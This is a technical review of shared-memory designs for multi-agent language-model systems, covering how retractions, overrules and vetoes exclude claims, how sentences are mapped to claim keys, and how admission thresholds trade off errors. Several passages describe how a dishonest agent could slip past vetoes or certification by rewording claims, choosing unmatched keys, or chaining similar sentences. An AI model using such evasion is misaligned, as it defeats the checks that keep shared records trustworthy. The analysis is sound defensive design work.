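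Contradicting a claim doesn't exclude it. If two agents give different deadlines and nobody retracts either, both claims stay active. If the designer has marked the deadline as single-valued, the software also creates a conflict object that lists both claims. A separate program, the resolver, may choose one of them for a particular task or abstain, but its choice doesn't change the record. So if a checksum agent only adds the claim "status: failed", it creates a visible conflict, and it has to file a retraction to veto the other claim.

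None of the four operations lets an agent withdraw a retraction, because a retraction can target only a claim. A retraction can name a claim that it supersedes, but this field has no effect on which claims are active. After a mistaken retraction by ID, an agent can assert the claim again under a new ID. This doesn't work after a mistaken retraction by reference, because the new assertion has the same reference and is inactive from the start. The agents would have to change the key or the value, which amounts to making a different claim.

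This can cause problems even when the retraction was correct. If the key is "nightly backup, status", with no date, retracting "completed" after tonight's failed checksum also excludes tomorrow's report of a successful backup. The designer has to include in the key everything that distinguishes one night's claim from the next.

StateFuse also places few limits on who may object. A retraction includes a reason, but the formula for active claims doesn't use it. An optional check can reject operations with invalid signatures or revoked keys before the merge. Otherwise, the formula lets an agent retract any claim for any reason. Volkov and colleagues state that the design does not tolerate Byzantine agents or prevent spam. Under the working definition, a StateFuse retraction is binding, but the designer still has to decide what makes one valid.

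Their largest test uses 282 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for the memory of language-model agents. The stored facts contradict one another, but the test involves no retractions. Volkov and colleagues compared StateFuse with a memory that keeps only the latest write and with simpler memories that keep everything, including a multi-value register, which stores all the competing values as a flat list. They also ran the memories that keep everything under a cautious policy, which abstains when the candidates are too close to choose between.

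| Memory and policy | Correct | Wrong | Conflicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateFuse, cautious | 64.9% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Multi-value register, cautious | 64.9% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Raw log, cautious | 64.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| StateFuse, no abstention | 97.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Multi-value register, no abstention | 97.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Latest write only | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Caution led to 92 fewer correct answers on these questions and only one fewer error. The latest-write memory gave 275 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, while cautious StateFuse gave 183 correct answers and 6 wrong ones and left 93 questions unanswered. Among the questions it did answer, StateFuse's error rate was slightly higher, at 3.2 percent against 2.5 percent. But the benchmark favours the latest write, because the correct answer is often the most recent fact and is never "unclear". The results are therefore weak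 evidence about cases like the backup, where an agent may repeat a mistaken report after the correction.

In a second test, agents worked through 50 synthetic tasks and could check facts before acting, with the same checking budget for every memory system. With cautious StateFuse, the agents succeeded on 80 percent of tasks before checking and 100 percent afterwards. With the latest-write memory, success rose only from 40 to 60 percent, and in the remaining 40 percent of tasks the agents acted confidently on something false.

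The cautious versions of the multi-value register and the raw log also reached 100 percent. StateFuse without abstention reached only 80 percent and made confident errors in the other 20 percent. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the competing claims and allowing abstention, while StateFuse's structure added nothing measurable. Volkov and colleagues likewise say that their results do not show that StateFuse is more accurate than a good flat list.

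Only the smallest test directly tests exclusion. In 13 tasks, an agent had to correct an earlier claim. Retraction by reference worked in all 13. Retraction by ID worked in 10 and failed in the three where the correcting agent did not have the claim's ID, as might happen if it had received the claim second-hand. The results confirm that the software does what the formula implies, but the tasks are synthetic and few. The test also assumes that the software will recognise when two statements make the same claim, which is often hard when agents write in ordinary language.

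StateFuse addresses that problem by having designers supply, for each predicate, a function that standardizes values, so that "25 March 2026" and "2026-03-25" can share a reference. All copies must use the same functions. A checking program can reject a function that gives unstable results on sample inputs, but a function that passes may still be unstable on other inputs.

### MELD: overruling by authority

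MELD merges memories that belong to different owners, who may word the same fact differently. When a claim arrives, the receiving memory compares it with the active claims it already holds and applies the first of these outcomes that fits:

1. Reject the claim if it is out of date or already has a status other than active.
2. Insert it as new if the memory holds no identical claim and nothing even loosely related.
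3. Record a conflict if a small language model trained to spot contradictions finds that it contradicts the closest existing claim.
4. Merge it with an existing claim if the two have the same wording and scope, or are close enough in meaning and meet some further conditions.
5. Relate the two claims with a link in all other cases, and keep both.

When two claims conflict, neither is excluded. Lovén and colleagues give the example of a company's rules on customer data. One agent in the European Union holds the claim that the company must keep customer data for seven years, and another publishes the claim that it must delete the data after two.

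Exclusion works through a claim's status, which can only move forward, from active to deprecated, then overruled, then revoked. To change a status, an agent adds a link to the record. Memories merge their links by union, and a claim takes the most advanced status that any valid link gives it. In the example, an EU authority with a regulator's rank publishes a link that overrules the two-year rule. If another link has deprecated that rule, every memory that receives both links computes "overruled", whichever came first. A peer can't revive the claim by sending the same sentence again.

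MELD uses two authority gates to limit what agents can do. The first checks the links that change a claim's status. An overrule counts only if its author belongs to the claim's area and has sufficient authority, so if an American agent tries to overrule an EU claim, MELD stores the attempt but ignores it. The second gate applies when a less authoritative source paraphrases a more authoritative source's claim. It stops the two from merging automatically, and MELD links them instead.

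A MELD veto therefore depends on who objects, unlike the backup rule, which depends on what kind of evidence the objector has. The checksum agent could exclude "the backup completed" only if an administrator had given it enough authority over that claim, and the status rule would then not require a checksum.

The timing of the authority check matters. MELD accepts every link into the record and checks validity only when it reads the status, using fields stored in the link itself. Lovén and colleagues compared this with checking each link on arrival against the claim's status at that moment. They delivered an overrule, a revocation and an outdated link in 200 random orders. Checking at reading time gave the same status every time, while checking on arrival left the claim overruled in about half of the orders and revoked in the rest. This illustrates the requirement that a validity test depend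 only on the contents of the record.

Lovén and colleagues also ran 30 trials, using three machines, to test recovery from a network partition, a break that leaves groups of machines unable to communicate. During the break, each side applied only its own change of status, so the sides disagreed. Afterwards, every machine received both changes in a random order. The machines' copies agreed again in all 30 trials with MELD, compared with 11 with a last-writer-wins rule.

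The comparison somewhat favors MELD because this version of last-writer-wins kept the last change to arrive, so machines that received the changes in different orders could end up with different results. A version that used unique timestamps would also have converged in all 30 trials, although it could have replaced a revocation with a later, weaker change. The trials do show that MELD's status rule works when messages arrive in different orders on separate machines. The 30-trial test simulated the break by withholding messages, but MELD also recovered in all ten trials of a further test over a real wide-area network, typically in about three seconds.

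Messages can also be lost. When a tenth of deliveries failed, agreement among twelve memories fell to about 12 percent. It returned to 100 percent once the memories periodically compared summaries of their links and fetched whatever was missing.

The rest of MELD's memory does not converge in this way. Each memory compares a new claim with what it already holds, so the outcome can depend on which claim came first. Lovén and colleagues delivered the same 16 claims in 200 random orders and got 177 different graphs of claims and links. The top search results also varied with the order for every query they tried. Two agents can therefore agree on the status of every claim and still get different search results. An overrule removes the same claim from both agents' results, but the remaining evidence they see can still differ.

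An overrule is also narrow and hard to undo. MELD compares new claims only with active ones, so it does not match a reworded copy of an overruled claim against the original. The copy can enter as a new claim or as one side of a conflict, and it stays active until somebody overrules it too. An authority that overrules a true claim by mistake can't restore that entry, because no link can move a status backwards. Lovén and colleagues suggest correcting errors by adding to the record, for example by publishing the claim again.

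The MELD paper states explicitly that the system determines a claim's status, but not whether the claim is true. The paper also assumes that no agent is malicious. All members of a group sign with a shared key, so a signature shows which group a message came from but not which member sent it. A dishonest member could claim a regulator's authority and overrule whatever it liked.

### LatticeMind: stronger evidence, then a language model

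*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties exclusion to the strength of the evidence, which is closer to the idea behind the checksum rule. It stores each item with a key, its content, its evidence, a time and a status, which can be proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A superseded item can never return to an earlier status. One central program makes all status changes. Zhou and colleagues compare their design to CRDTs, but it has a single shared record and no rule for merging separate copies.

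LatticeMind uses an ordinary program, with no language model, to look for mechanical conflicts such as circular dependencies or two bookings of the same resource at overlapping times. When it tracks the state of a software project, it also scores competing claims about the same fact by their type of evidence. A change to the code scores 60, an observation of the running system 40, a human note 12 and an observation marked as stale 4. A claim gets 40 more points if it cites a commit, a recorded change in the project's history. The claim with the higher score wins, and the newer claim wins a tie. A language model decides only if neither rule settles the conflict.

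These scores work like a graded veto. The formula has no term for the number of sources, so a code change outranks a human note no matter how many people wrote the same note. A new claim supersedes an existing one if it is stronger. If it is weaker, it stays in the record as contested, where agents can still see it.

The result then depends on the weights, which can produce odd rankings. A stale observation that cites a commit scores 44, which beats a fresh observation of the running system that cites none. In the backup dispute, the log entry and the failed checksum would probably both count as observations of the running system, so they would tie at 40 and the newer one would win. A log reader could then displace the checksum result by reading the same log again, which is the fault that makes last-writer-wins unsuitable for vetoes. To prevent this, the designer would have to give checksums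 their own, higher weight.

The main experiment tests a different part of the system, using 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark in which sources contradict one another. For each question, three agents each read one of three sources. Zhou and colleagues removed labels such as "authoritative source" so that no method could follow them. LatticeMind answered 73 of the 75 correctly (0.97). Majority voting scored 0.61, a debate between the agents 0.45, and a single agent that read all three sources 0.63.

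In this experiment, a language model decided which claim was more credible, using cues in the text such as citations and signs of how recent a source was. LatticeMind called the model 1.29 times per question on average. The result suggests that settling conflicts when writing to memory can work much better than voting on the final answer. It is not evidence for a deterministic veto, because the model's choice between claims was not deterministic.

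Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, on 50 questions:

| Version of LatticeMind | Accuracy | Compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.96 | – |
| Without the symbolic checker | 0.84 | p = 0.07 |
| Without the language-model reconciler | 0.82 | p = 0.04 |

They take the drops as a sign that the two parts complement each other. The test makes this hard to establish, because the language model runs only when the checker issues a warning. Removing the checker therefore also stopped the language model from running, so both reduced versions lacked it. The checker may also have done little filtering, since in the full version it reported an average of three conflicts per question, which is every possible pair among three agents.

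LatticeMind still scored 0.82 without its language-model reconciler. A baseline that combined the same agents' findings without reconciling them scored only 0.32, although on the full 75 questions. Zhou and colleagues say this baseline differs from LatticeMind only in lacking reconciliation. If so, removing LatticeMind's reconciler should have lowered its score to about the same level. Something else in the system probably accounts for much of the gain, perhaps the way it presents the stored claims to the model that answers.

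A separate test of the fixed evidence scores, using questions about the changing state of software projects, gave mixed results. On synthetic project histories full of outdated notes, LatticeMind scored 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the best summary written by a language model. On histories taken from a real code repository, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a summary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their fixed categories can miss details that a good summary keeps.

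The paper does not present LatticeMind as a replacement for debate or search. On four planning benchmarks, with 10 to 15 tasks each, it came first outright on only one. All the ConflictBank results come from one commercially hosted model at its default settings. A repeat of the 50-question test got the same questions right and wrong, but this doesn't show how another model would do.

### MemTX: following a claim to its consequences

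StateFuse's formula deactivates only the claims listed in a retraction, so any conclusions that agents have already drawn from those claims and stored separately remain active. This weakness seems to be common. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for facts that follow from stored records but don't appear in any of them, finds that current memory systems rarely update what depends on an implicit change.

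In MemTX, each record lists the records it came from. When an agent revokes a claim, the system follows these lists, revokes every belief derived from the claim, and sets derived summaries aside for rebuilding. If an agent has already acted on the claim, the system marks the action for reversal if possible and otherwise logs it as irreversible. A revoked record cannot come back. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), published shortly before MemTX, found almost no work on this kind of rollback across multiple agents.

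MemTX also controls what enters memory. An agent first stages a claim as a draft. The system checks the agent's confidence, the claim's period of validity, whether it conflicts with other claims about the same fact, and whether it depends on something already revoked. If two claims conflict, the one from the more authoritative source usually wins. If the conflicting claims come from different sources with equal authority, the system holds back the new claim until a user reviews it. It also blocks irreversible actions while relevant drafts are pending, so an agent couldn't delete the old backup while its claim that the new backup had completed was still a draft.

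Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases they wrote themselves and on 56 harder ones that combined several faults. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models they used, MemTX completed 76 percent of the ordinary cases, about the same as the best alternative's 78 percent. On the harder cases, MemTX led by 93 percent to 77 percent.

Two kinds of failure matter for vetoes. In the first, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source. MemTX and all eight alternatives failed every one of these cases with every model, because a system can't follow a link that was never recorded. In the second, MemTX rejected an outdated claim for arriving late, and the agent resubmitted it. The newer claim was already in place when the second attempt began, so that attempt no longer counted as late and could win on authority. A lasting veto on the outdated claim, such as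 a StateFuse retraction by reference, would have blocked the second attempt too.

### CodeCRDT: agreement without a veto

Convergence alone does not make a shared record coherent. Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, had up to five language-model agents write parts of the same small program in a document built on a CRDT. Every copy of the text converged across 600 runs, half with agents working in parallel and half in sequence. But the agents sometimes declared the same thing twice or used a value as the wrong type. The CRDT cannot detect such conflicts because it merges characters without interpreting them.

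Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs by hand and estimates that 5 to 10 percent had conflicts of this sort. He calls the estimate preliminary. He also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, which can't average out to 10 percent or less if all three figures measure the same thing.

CodeCRDT has no veto. After the agents finish, another agent runs the compiler's checks and either repairs faulty code or flags it for review. A designer could turn a failed check into a veto, since the checks are fixed and give the same result on every machine. That veto would exclude code that does not compile, but would still let through code that compiles and does the wrong thing.

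The table shows which parts of the five systems are deterministic and distinguishes the mechanisms that exclude a claim from those that only display a conflict.

| System | Deterministic | Not deterministic | Excludes a claim | Only displays a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFuse | Merging, retractions and conflict detection | Optional language-model resolver | Retraction by ID or by reference | Conflict object listing the active candidates |
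| MELD | Claim status, including the authority check | Comparison of new claims with stored ones, which depends on arrival order | Authorised overrule or revocation | Link between contradictory claims |
| LatticeMind | Symbolic checks and evidence scores | Language-model reconciler | Replacement by a stronger claim | Weaker claim marked as contested |
| MemTX | Tracing declared derivations after a revocation | Entry checks, which follow fixed rules but depend on the order of submission | Revocation or a failed entry check | None, since disputed claims wait outside the usable memory |
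| CodeCRDT | Merging of text | Repairs by the evaluating agent | None | Compiler errors flagged for review |

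## Who decides that two sentences make the same claim?

A merge rule compares claim keys, the identifiers a system uses to tell whether two statements make the same claim. Agents write sentences, so an earlier step must assign each sentence a key. If that step gives "the backup completed" and "the backup finished successfully" different keys, a veto on one leaves the other in the admitted set, and every copy of the record contains the same error.

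### From a sentence to a key

The step usually has four parts:

1. Extraction: a language model picks out the separate claims in a message. "The backup ran late but completed" contains two.
2. Normalisation: ordinary code puts names, units and dates into a standard form, as in StateFuse.
3. Key assignment: the system builds a key from the normalised fields, or looks for a stored claim with a similar meaning and reuses its key.
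4. Contradiction detection: a natural-language-inference model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The check for contradictions matters because a claim and its denial often share nearly all their words. When Lovén and colleagues matched claims in MELD by key and similarity alone, they got seven false merges, a rate of 9 percent.

Ordinary code gives the same result on every machine. A language model does so only if every machine uses the same weights, prompt and software, and always picks the most probable next word. Even then, keys that depend on a computed number may not match. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran texts through the same model and got values that differed from the stored ones by up to 0.00000036. Rounding makes a mismatch rarer but can't rule it out,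 because 0.1249999 rounds to 0.12 and 0.1250001 rounds to 0.13.

Running the model once and storing the resulting key with the claim is safer. Other agents then copy the key instead of recomputing it. However, this lets the agent that files a claim choose the claim's key, and a dishonest agent could choose one that matches no veto.

A repeatable mapping can also be wrong every time. If the extractor always drops dates, every agent will get the same undated keys, and vetoes will cover too many claims, as undated retractions do in StateFuse. A prompt's wording can cause similar errors. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) lists five prompts, written by a language model, for deciding whether two statements match. Under one prompt, statements match if they convey the same overall message or conclusion, while under another they only need to describe the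 same event or situation. "The backup completed" and "the backup failed" describe the same event, so that prompt, taken literally, matches a claim with its denial.

### One veto and four restatements

Suppose the checksum agent finds a corrupt file and vetoes the claim "the backup of 3 March completed". Other agents then file four more claims:

- a paraphrase, "the 3 March backup finished successfully"
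- a narrower version, "the database part of the 3 March backup completed"
- a version with a changed date, "the backup of 4 March completed"
- a claim that implies the vetoed one, "every backup this week completed"

The veto should exclude the paraphrase. It should also exclude the claim about the whole week, because anyone who accepts that claim can infer the vetoed one. The claim about 4 March should stay, and so should the narrower claim, since the corrupt file may lie outside the database. The table shows how three kinds of key would handle these claims.

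| Restatement | Correct result | Key is the exact wording | Key is "backup, completed" | Key is part, date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Exclude | Admits (wrong) | Excludes | Excludes |
| Narrower version | Admit | Admits | Excludes (wrong) | Admits |
| Changed date | Admit | Admits | Excludes (wrong) | Admits |
| Claim about the week | Exclude | Admits (wrong) | Excludes | Admits (wrong) |

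A narrow key lets restatements of a vetoed claim through, and a broad key blocks true claims. The key with three fields does better, but it misses the claim about the week because it treats "this week" and "3 March" as different dates.

If those two claims had the same key, a veto on "every backup this week completed" would also exclude "the backup of 3 March completed", even if the only bad backup was on 5 March. Sharing a key is symmetric, but a veto should apply in only one direction, to every sentence that entails the vetoed claim.

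Researchers who group sentences by meaning usually require entailment both ways. *Propaganda AI* (2025), for example, treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, and has GPT-4o-mini make the judgement. This test would catch the paraphrase and miss the claim about the week. A one-way test gets all four restatements right, provided that the model judges entailment correctly. (Claims that imply the vetoed one only in combination still require nogoods.)

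Two error rates measure how well a system sets the scope of its vetoes:

- escape rate = claims a veto should exclude but doesn't ÷ all claims it should exclude
- over-blocking rate = claims a veto excludes but shouldn't ÷ all claims it should leave alone

Broadening the key usually lowers the escape rate and raises the over-blocking rate.

*FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, splits compound statements and then checks whether two claims state the same thing under the same conditions. A narrower result doesn't match a broader claim if the omitted conditions could change whether the claim is true. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, 96.4 percent of the accepted matches were correct, and the system found 94.1 percent of the true matches. A veto system with the same matcher would therefore miss about 6 percent of paraphrases of vetoed claims. The real figure is probably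 higher, because a similarity search chose the candidate pairs and the audit could not count matches that the search missed.

The claim returns to the admitted set if even one rewording gets through. If each new wording had an independent 6 percent chance of getting through, at least one of ten would do so about 46 percent of the time. An agent that rewords its claim after each rejection might succeed more often.

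### Certifying that agents mean the same thing

Xu, Ounis and colleagues tried to certify that a group of agents agree in meaning as well as in their verdict. Each agent judges whether some evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and explains why. An encoder model turns each submission into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a direction in space. A small angle between two embeddings is supposed to indicate similar meanings.

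This protocol needs at least 3f + 1 agents, where f is again the greatest number that may be dishonest. It treats submissions as having the same meaning if at least 2f + 1 of them share a verdict and have embeddings within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of one central submission's embedding. It then issues a certificate, signed by 2f + 1 agents, for the verdict and a rounded average of the embeddings. If no such group exists, it can certify the verdict alone or issue nothing.

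The certificate comes with four guarantees, which rest on different assumptions:

| What is guaranteed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Honest agents publish the same result | Nobody can forge signatures, honest agents receive the same submissions, and the encoder gives identical numbers on every machine |
| At least f + 1 honest agents signed | Nobody can forge signatures |
| The average lies within 1.3 radians of every honest submission in the group | Every submission in the group lies within 0.65 radians of its centre |
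| The verdict is the most common one among honest agents | The verdict leads by more than f votes |

The encoder did not give identical numbers, so the assumption behind the first guarantee is doubtful. The original protocol also didn't require the lead that the last guarantee needs. In one test, eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient", and two dishonest agents joined the three who had chosen "support". A fixed rule broke the five-five tie in favour of "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's view. Requiring a lead of one vote prevents this failure but doesn't provide the full guarantee.

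Xu, Ounis and colleagues also prove that checking meaning can't certify more verdicts than counting votes if both methods must guarantee a correct verdict. With n = 10 agents, f = 2 of them dishonest, the meaning check requires a group of more than (n + f)/2 = 6 agents, so at least seven. At most three agents can then hold another verdict, so the group leads by at least four votes, and the vote count requires a lead of only three. On 50 climate claims, the two methods certified the same ones.

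The check also did little to keep bad reasoning out of the certified group. Xu, Ounis and colleagues tested it with 40 generated attacks that kept the honest agents' verdict and cited real evidence but corrupted the explanation. Some changed its scope, for example by altering a time span or turning "some" into "all". Depending on the type of attack, 70 to 100 percent entered the group. The encoder had little chance of stopping them because honest agents worded their explanations so differently. A tenth of honest submissions lay more than 0.99 radians from the honest centre, while the median attack of each type lay only 0.58 to 0.85 radians away.

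In a larger test with 200 attacks, comparing each submission's words with those used in most other submissions worked much better than the encoder. It rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest submission 87 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 74 percent for the encoder (50 percent is chance). Word overlap also gives exactly the same result every time. But it works poorly for vetoes, because a paraphrase can share few words with the vetoed claim, while a denial such as "the backup did not complete" shares most of them.

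In a separate test closer to the veto problem, Xu, Ounis and colleagues examined whether someone who had only a short summary of the agents' submissions could tell faithful restatements from corrupted ones. The faithful restatements deliberately used different words, and embeddings scored 74 percent against 64 for word overlap. When the corruption was a change of scope, embeddings scored only 62 percent. A system that matches claims by embedding would therefore probably struggle to tell a paraphrase from a version with a changed date.

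### Replicating beliefs that are close enough

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a looser standard called epistemic state replication. Agents share an identical log of evidence, but each keeps its own graph of beliefs, with links showing what each belief rests on. A function E maps an agent's state to a point in a "meaning space". Two states count as compatible if their points are at most a chosen distance ε apart.

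He and Yu tie this distance to what agents may do. One of their options requires agents to agree on which safety-critical actions are allowed. In the backup case, two agents could describe the night's events differently as long as both ruled out deleting last week's copy. This is a sensible test of whether a difference in wording matters, but it depends on E, which could be a set of fixed policy rules, a program that extracts fields, a trained classifier, an embedding with a threshold or a human reviewer. These could produce very different results for the same two beliefs.

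Their main theorem bounds the expected distance between two agents after t shared updates:

E[dₜ] ≤ γᵗd₀ + δ(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ)

E[dₜ] is the average of the distance dₜ, and d₀ is the starting distance. Each update shrinks the distance to at most γ times its previous value, then adds an average error of at most δ. If γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the bound approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. The agents may never agree exactly, and an average distance of 0.25 could mean a distance of 0.5 half the time and 0 the rest.

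The theorem assumes that every update arrives, the evidence log only grows, the meaning space is bounded, errors stay small on average, and every shared update brings the agents closer together. He and Yu call the last assumption strong and expect it to hold for language models only under strict conditions, including a bounded set of concepts and explicit rules for resolving contradictions. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a good system of claim keys would have to provide. Two agents could also be close on average and still disagree about whether a particular veto applies.

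Like MemTX, the system removes a false belief along with everything derived from it, but it then tries to rebuild the beliefs that had other support. He and Yu prove that every belief still active afterwards either never depended on the false one or has been rebuilt without it. The proof relies on recorded links, so it doesn't cover restatements. Their published pseudocode compares a new belief only with active ones, and nothing in it stops an agent from adding the removed belief again in new words. The pseudocode also skips the contradiction check when two beliefs are within ε of each other. If E is an embedding, "the backup completed" and "the backup never completed" could easily be that close.

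The experiment simulated five agents managing 100 cloud services. After a false report that a database had crashed, agents that kept the false belief made 6.4 further errors per failure on average, compared with 0.15 when the system removed it. He and Yu have data from only one run and call the result illustrative. The experiment doesn't test whether E correctly recognises beliefs that mean the same thing.

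### Why similarity breaks a merge

An equivalence relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Equal keys always have this property, but similar meanings don't. Consider three sentences:

- A: "The 3 March backup completed."
- B: "The 3 March backup completed except for a few temporary files."
- C: "The 3 March backup completed except for a few files."

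Suppose a matching program accepts A with B and B with C, but rejects A with C. When two sentences match, the merge keeps the one on the left. The result then depends on the grouping:

- (A ⊔ B) ⊔ C = {A} ⊔ {C} = {A, C}
- A ⊔ (B ⊔ C) = {A} ⊔ {B} = {A}

The merge isn't associative, so agents that receive the same three sentences can end up with different records, even though the matching program always gives the same answers. The second record no longer contains the warning about missing files.

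The grouping no longer depends on order if the system keeps every sentence and groups them only when somebody reads the record. *VISTA* (2026) and *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) both group answers this way, linking every pair that entail each other and treating each connected set as one meaning. But if the matching program makes the judgements above, B now connects A to C, so a veto on A also excludes C, which may be true. A dishonest agent could exploit this by filing sentences that connect a vetoed claim to one it wants to suppress.

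The software that Xu, Ounis and colleagues tested had this fault. Their definition requires every submission to be close to one centre, but the program accepted any chain in which each submission was close to the next. In a chain of five submissions, each 0.65 radians from the next, the two ends can be 2.6 radians apart, or about 149 degrees. Of 73 certified groups, five met only the looser condition. Enforcing the definition hardly changed the main results, though chaining did help some attacks get in.

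*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) avoids long chains by comparing each new answer with the most probable answer in each existing group. The paper acknowledges that this method still assumes equivalence is transitive within a group. Automatic groupings also differ from human ones. In tests reported in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two-way entailment methods agreed with human annotators on roughly 80 to 90 percent of pairs.

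A veto doesn't actually need groups. It needs only a fixed test, m(c, v), of whether claim c falls under veto v:

- admitted set of (C, V) = every claim c in C for which no veto v in V makes m(c, v) true

The result depends only on C and V, so agents with the same record still reach the same verdict. The test compares each claim directly with the vetoed one, so matches don't chain from one claim to the next. The test can also be one-way entailment, since m doesn't have to be symmetric. Comparing claims takes more computation than looking up a key, because the system has to check every claim against every veto. If m uses a language model, agents should store each judgement in the record, so that different machines don't compute different answers. A claim then stays admitted until the judgement against it arrives.

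### Giving agents a fixed vocabulary

Designers can avoid most of these comparisons by having agents fill in a form instead of writing a sentence. A claim about a backup might consist of a set of parts, a set of dates and a status chosen from "completed", "failed" and "not checked". Ordinary code can then work out which claims a veto covers. For the status "completed", a veto covers any claim whose parts and dates include all those in the vetoed claim. This rule gives the right result for all four restatements. For example, the veto excludes the claim about "this week", which includes 3 March, but not the claim about 4 March, which is a different date, or the claim about the database, which is only part of the backup.

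Xu, Ounis and colleagues found some evidence that restricting the output helps. In a small test with eight tasks, they limited agents to answers of at most six words. The median distance of honest answers from their centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while the median for attacks stayed near 0.7. A form with fixed fields reduced the honest distance only to 0.33, perhaps because agents could still fill in the fields with different words. A vocabulary may therefore have to fix the permitted values as well as the fields. Xu, Ounis and colleagues point out that when honest answers become nearly identical, an exact text comparison can replace the encoder.

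The restriction has several drawbacks. Someone has to anticipate what agents will need to report. If an agent finds that every file is intact but the access permissions are gone, it has to omit the missing permissions or force the finding into the nearest category. Each status also needs its own scope rule. "At least one backup failed this week" is weaker than "the 3 March backup failed", so applying the rule for "completed" to "failed" would give the wrong answer. All the agents must also use the same version of the vocabulary, so adding a term requires coordination.

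Filling in the form still requires interpretation. An agent that misreads a log can choose the wrong date or status, and if the record keeps only the form, nobody can check that choice against the original sentence.

In Semenov and Aksenov's model, each change to the shared data lists the earlier changes it relies on. A conflict arises when one agent relies on a change that another discards at the same time. Software can detect this without reading any text or comparing meanings, but only if the agents have declared what they rely on.

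Many designers will want to keep some free text, because a fixed list of terms can't capture every reason. *The Concept*, which describes a software agent that runs shell commands, requires the agent to label every command with one of seven types, such as collecting information or testing a hypothesis, and to add a reason in its own words. A shared record could store claims the same way, but a veto on the fixed terms wouldn't cover the free text. Agents could still read the vetoed claim that "the 3 March backup completed" if it appeared in the reason field of an admitted claim.

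## Do admission rules keep false beliefs out without losing true ones?

Even if a system matches every restatement to the right veto, the veto may be wrong. An admission policy determines whether a proposed claim enters the shared record, and it can admit a false claim or reject a true one. A stricter policy usually admits fewer false claims but rejects more true ones, so its value depends on both error rates.

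### Independent objections

Suppose n agents check every claim and a single objection excludes it. Each agent wrongly objects to a true claim with probability a and rightly objects to a false one with probability d. A claim survives only if every agent stays silent, so if the agents judge independently:

- share of true claims admitted = (1 − a)ⁿ
- share of false claims admitted = (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose five agents each object to 5 percent of true claims (a = 0.05) and 40 percent of false ones (d = 0.4). The rule then admits 77 percent of true claims and 8 percent of false ones. Together, the agents catch far more false claims than any one of them would alone, but they also reject far more true ones.

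A majority rule excludes a claim only if at least three of the five object. On the same numbers, the rules compare as follows:

| Objections needed | True claims admitted | False claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single veto) | 77% | 8% |
| 2 | 98% | 34% |
| 3 (majority) | 99.9% | 68% |

The majority rule admits more false claims than one agent working alone, which would admit 60 percent of them. Each agent catches fewer than half of the false claims, so most agents usually miss any given one, and adding agents makes this more likely. With twenty agents, a majority rule would admit 87 percent of false claims. If any one of the twenty could veto a claim, the group would admit almost no false ones, but it would also reject 64 percent of true ones.

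An intermediate threshold does much better. If four of the twenty agents must object to block a claim, the rule admits 98.4 percent of true claims and 1.6 percent of false ones. In general, if the required share of objectors lies between a and d, both error rates approach zero as more independent agents join. The designer of a k-of-n veto therefore needs a rough idea of a and d to choose the threshold.

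### When agents share sources

These figures depend heavily on the agents judging claims independently. If all five read the same log and would judge it the same way, they amount to one agent, and the veto admits 95 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as judges, measures the correlation ρ between judges' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. It then predicts a jury's accuracy with a beta-binomial model. Applied to vetoes, the model gives each false claim its own detection rate, which all the agents share and which averages d. Some false claims are then easy for everyone to catch and others are hard for everyone. With s = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that no agent objects to a false claim is the product, for i from 0 to n − 1, of

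((1 − d)s + i) ÷ (s + i).

Replacing d with a gives the result for true claims. For the five agents above:

| Correlation ρ | Veto: true admitted | Veto: false admitted | Majority: true admitted | Majority: false admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 8% | 99.9% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 18% | 98% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 34% | 96% | 61% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 95% | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the share of false claims that escape the veto. The false alarms overlap too, so fewer true claims are lost.

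Using different models can make their errors less correlated. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared panels of three judges with single judges and found that varying the model reduced bias more than varying the rating scale or the detail of the prompt. The gains shrank with each added judge. Different models can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same faulty log.

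Agents should also file their objections before they see one another's answers. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one deciding agent the opinions of five peers, some of whom were told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three.

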